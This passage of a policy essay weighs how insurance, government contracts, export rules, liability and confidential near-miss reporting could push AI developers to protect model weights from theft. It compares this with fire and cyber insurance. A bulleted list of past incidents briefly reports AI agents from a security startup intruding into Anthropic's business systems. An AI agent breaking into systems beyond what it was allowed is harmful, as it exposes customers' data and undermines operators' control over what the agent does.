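The records also suggest that sprinklers save lives. NFPA has found that the death rate per reported home fire is roughly 90 percent lower where sprinklers are present. If every home had sprinklers and the same reduction applied, about 2,600 of the 2,890 deaths in home fires in 2023 would have been prevented. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because homes with sprinklers tend to be newer and have better alarms and wiring.

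Records of losses don't automatically lead to rules. The International Code Council's model code for houses has required sprinklers in new homes since its 2009 edition, but homebuilders objected to the cost and most states removed the requirement. Requirements for wired smoke alarms met less resistance. Fire reports showed that many alarms failed because the battery was dead or missing, and codes now generally require alarms in new homes to run on the building's wiring, with a battery as backup.

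### The record of weight thefts

Anyone who wants to price the risk of model weights being stolen has almost no recorded losses to work from. Neither of the two leaks that RAND discussed involved a break-in at a guarded data center. In 2023, Meta shared its model with outside researchers, and someone posted it online. Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

The other known cases involved secrets of different kinds:

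- In early 2023 an intruder read discussions of AI designs on an internal OpenAI forum, but did not reach the systems where the company kept its models.
- In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers.
- In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok chatbot before a planned move to OpenAI.
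- In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion into its business systems by a security startup's AI agents, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). According to Anthropic, the intrusion exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights or source code.

There is no publicly confirmed case of a thief copying the weights of a leading model from a developer's protected systems. That may mean that the defenses have worked, or that the best thieves have not been noticed. Victims also keep quiet about intrusions, as OpenAI did with one that the public learned of more than a year later from The New York Times.

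This record would give an insurer little basis for setting a premium. As a rough calculation, suppose ten developers were exposed for four years each and suffered two leaks in total. The average rate would be 5 percent per developer per year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 18 percent. For a policy that paid out $2 billion after a theft, the expected annual loss would be between $12 million and $361 million. An insurer that charged the lower figure might go bankrupt, and few developers would voluntarily pay the higher one. The calculation also assumes that there were no hidden thefts and that future attackers will resemble past ones.

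Even a correctly priced policy would cover only the developer's share of the harm, mainly lost revenue. Rivals, foreign dissidents and the victims of a cyberattack made with the stolen model have no insurance against its theft. Fire insurers partly avoided this problem because one company often covered many buildings on the same street, so it also bore the losses when a fire spread, but no insurer covers everyone a stolen model might hurt.

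### What cyber insurance has achieved

In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would do for computers what they had done for buildings, by learning from claims which protections worked and giving discounts for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but insurers largely failed to improve security in this way.

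Insurers lacked good data because companies had no legal duty to report most attacks other than breaches of personal information. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also rarely inspected what they covered. Most relied on long questionnaires, in which a company could report that it used multifactor authentication without mentioning old accounts where it had forgotten to enable it. Brokers and customers wanted quick, unobtrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose business to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security could pay about the same as a careless one, as the owner of a brick warehouse often had in 1904.

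Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might later use the record in court.

Many policies also exclude attacks sponsored by foreign states, an exclusion that matters most for model weights. An insurer with that exclusion has no financial interest in whether a site can stop the attackers RAND describes at SL4 and SL5, though it might still care about the criminals and insiders at SL3.

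Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is kinder to cyber insurers, crediting their nervousness in the 2010s with making multifactor authentication standard in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it. They base their case mainly on how insurers price and check policies, rather than on comparing attacks at insured and uninsured companies, so insurance may have helped somewhat more than they allow. Still, the department had hoped for far more than one useful requirement.

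### Could AI insurers do better?

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia, which encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. They think insurers could likewise audit AI companies, pay for safety research and set standards. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that develops standards and risk models for AI insurance, and Trout works with it, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea.

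Trout (2025) gives the most detailed reply to the skeptics in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that insurers can require a safeguard as a condition of coverage even when they can't calculate how much it should lower the premium. A crude premium based on a company's size may also discourage the company from expanding too fast.

Trout agrees that an ordinary insurance market would achieve little. Insurers that compete for many small policies tend to wait for claims rather than study the risk beforehand. The largest AI companies would probably insure themselves through subsidiaries, which have no reason to impose strict terms on their parent companies. Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of coverage for specified catastrophes, and would forbid them to buy it from their subsidiaries. The proposal would encourage them to form a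 mutual insurer, and if they didn't, the government could make insurers create a joint pool.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for tying insurance to inspections. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find. It has a monopoly on certain required coverage, so a competitor can't take its customers by offering easier inspections.

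A mutual that covers every leading developer would suit weight theft in one respect, because it would have a reason to improve security at the weakest site. When one company improves its security, thieves may move on to another. This benefits an insurer that covers only the first company, but not a mutual that covers them all.

In other respects, theft would be hard to insure. Trout concedes that intentional misuse and crime pose significant additional hurdles for insurers, and that insurers deal poorly with harms discovered years later, as they did with asbestos. If a spy copied a model in 2027 and used it in 2030, it would be hard to tell which year's policy should pay. A mutual with five members also couldn't spread its risk as the factory mutuals did. A $2 billion payout for one theft would cost each member $400 million, and a flaw in a widely used chip could expose all five at once.

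Insurers may not offer the required coverage. After talking with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout each year for coverage of a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Many are already withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

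For SL3 threats, a mutual insurer with its own inspectors seems worth trying. For insurance to cover theft by states, a government would have to forbid insurers from excluding it, as they usually do, and probably promise to cover the largest losses itself. The government would then carry much of the risk, so it might as well set the security requirements too.

### Other sources of pressure

Several other institutions could give a developer a financial or legal reason to protect its weights.

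| Source of pressure | Whom it reaches | What it could price or require |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Developers that want federal contracts | Higher payment for a certified site, or no contract without one |
| Export conditions | Operators abroad that need American chips | Site design, vetted staff and inspections |
| Customers' contracts | Companies that host or store weights for a developer | Specified controls, with damages for a breach |
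| Liability | Developers that a court can reach | Some of the harm done with stolen weights |
| Reporting of near misses | Every leading developer, if the law requires it | Reports of attempted thefts and failed controls |

**Government purchasing** is the easiest of these to start, because the government can write its own contracts. Mitch and colleagues outline a program with three tiers of security and regular audits by outside assessors. Developers can turn such contracts down, so the amount offered matters. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Paying 10 percent more for a secure site would add at most $20 million to each contract, which might cover staff vetting but would cover only a small part of the cost of rebuilding a $10 billion cluster.

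**Export conditions** could affect how data centers are built. IAPS expects many AI data centers to be built outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. It suggests using export licenses, and the authorizations that let trusted foreign buyers receive chips more easily, to discourage the use of Chinese components. The same permits could require a security standard. Because an AI data center can't run without chips, the government has leverage before delivery, much like a city official who can withhold a certificate of occupancy. After delivery, it can mainly threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. Export rules also can't improve security at data centers in the United States.

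**Customers' contracts** are unlikely to do much to protect models, because customers mostly want to protect their own data. A bank that uses a model to summarize documents loses little if a foreign government copies the model. Contracts are more useful when the developer is the customer. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company could require two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data, with payment due if the cloud company failed to provide them. It could impose similar terms on anyone who runs its model on their own premises, which might have helped Mistral. Lenders could also set conditions, as mortgage lenders did when they required borrowers to buy fire insurance.

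Liability could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI notes that developers and their customers gain most of the benefit of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. The institute's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argue that insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law first holds them responsible.

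A court would need a victim, a known theft and evidence linking the two to hold a developer liable. A spy agency that quietly studies a stolen model leaves none of these. In other cases, the harm may be too large for the developer to pay. A company with $5 billion of assets loses everything whether it causes $25 billion of damage or $50 billion, so it gains nothing by preventing half of the larger loss. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss. Courts could award them in smaller cases, while the company can still pay. However, California's frontier AI law limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff.

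If developers are liable only for negligence, courts will tend to compare a developer with the rest of the industry. Trout points out that this can bring the worst companies up to the usual standard but gives the industry little reason to raise that standard. Strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, avoids this problem. But if it covered theft, a company would also have to pay when the thief was a foreign intelligence service that its own government might have been unable to stop.

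### Reporting near misses in confidence

Successful thefts may always be too rare to learn from, but failed attempts and broken controls should be more common. A site could report that an employee had tried to copy an unusually large file, that someone had approved a sensitive operation alone, or that a simulated attack had gone undetected for 30 hours. If ten sites each reported 20 such events a month, a regulator would have 2,400 a year.

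Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Similarly, the factory mutuals' oil table showed each mill how it compared with the others without naming them.

IAPS wants AI companies to share near misses with governments, which could give them declassified intelligence about attackers in return. It also hopes companies would improve their security to protect their reputations. Keeping the reports secret would somewhat weaken that incentive, because a company has little to fear from a report that nobody else can connect to it. A workable compromise would let the regulator see which company filed a report, while other developers would see only the method of attack and the control that failed.

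Schwarcz and Wolff think reporting has to be compulsory. American policymakers spent years expecting insurers to collect data on cyberattacks before Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022. Compulsory reports can still be confidential, and the law could bar the use of an honest report in lawsuits without protecting the company from the consequences of the theft itself.

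Companies might also cooperate more readily with an agency that helped them. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation can bring security software, intelligence about threats and free help after attacks. A former Homeland Security official predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

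Like inspectors' records, the reports would need protection from thieves. They would also be biased, because sites can report only the attempts they notice. A site with poor monitoring may therefore look safer than one with good monitoring. The regulator could correct for some of this bias by running its own unannounced drills and comparing what share each site detects. After a few years, an insurer could use those detection rates to set premiums, even if nobody had yet confirmed a theft from a guarded site.
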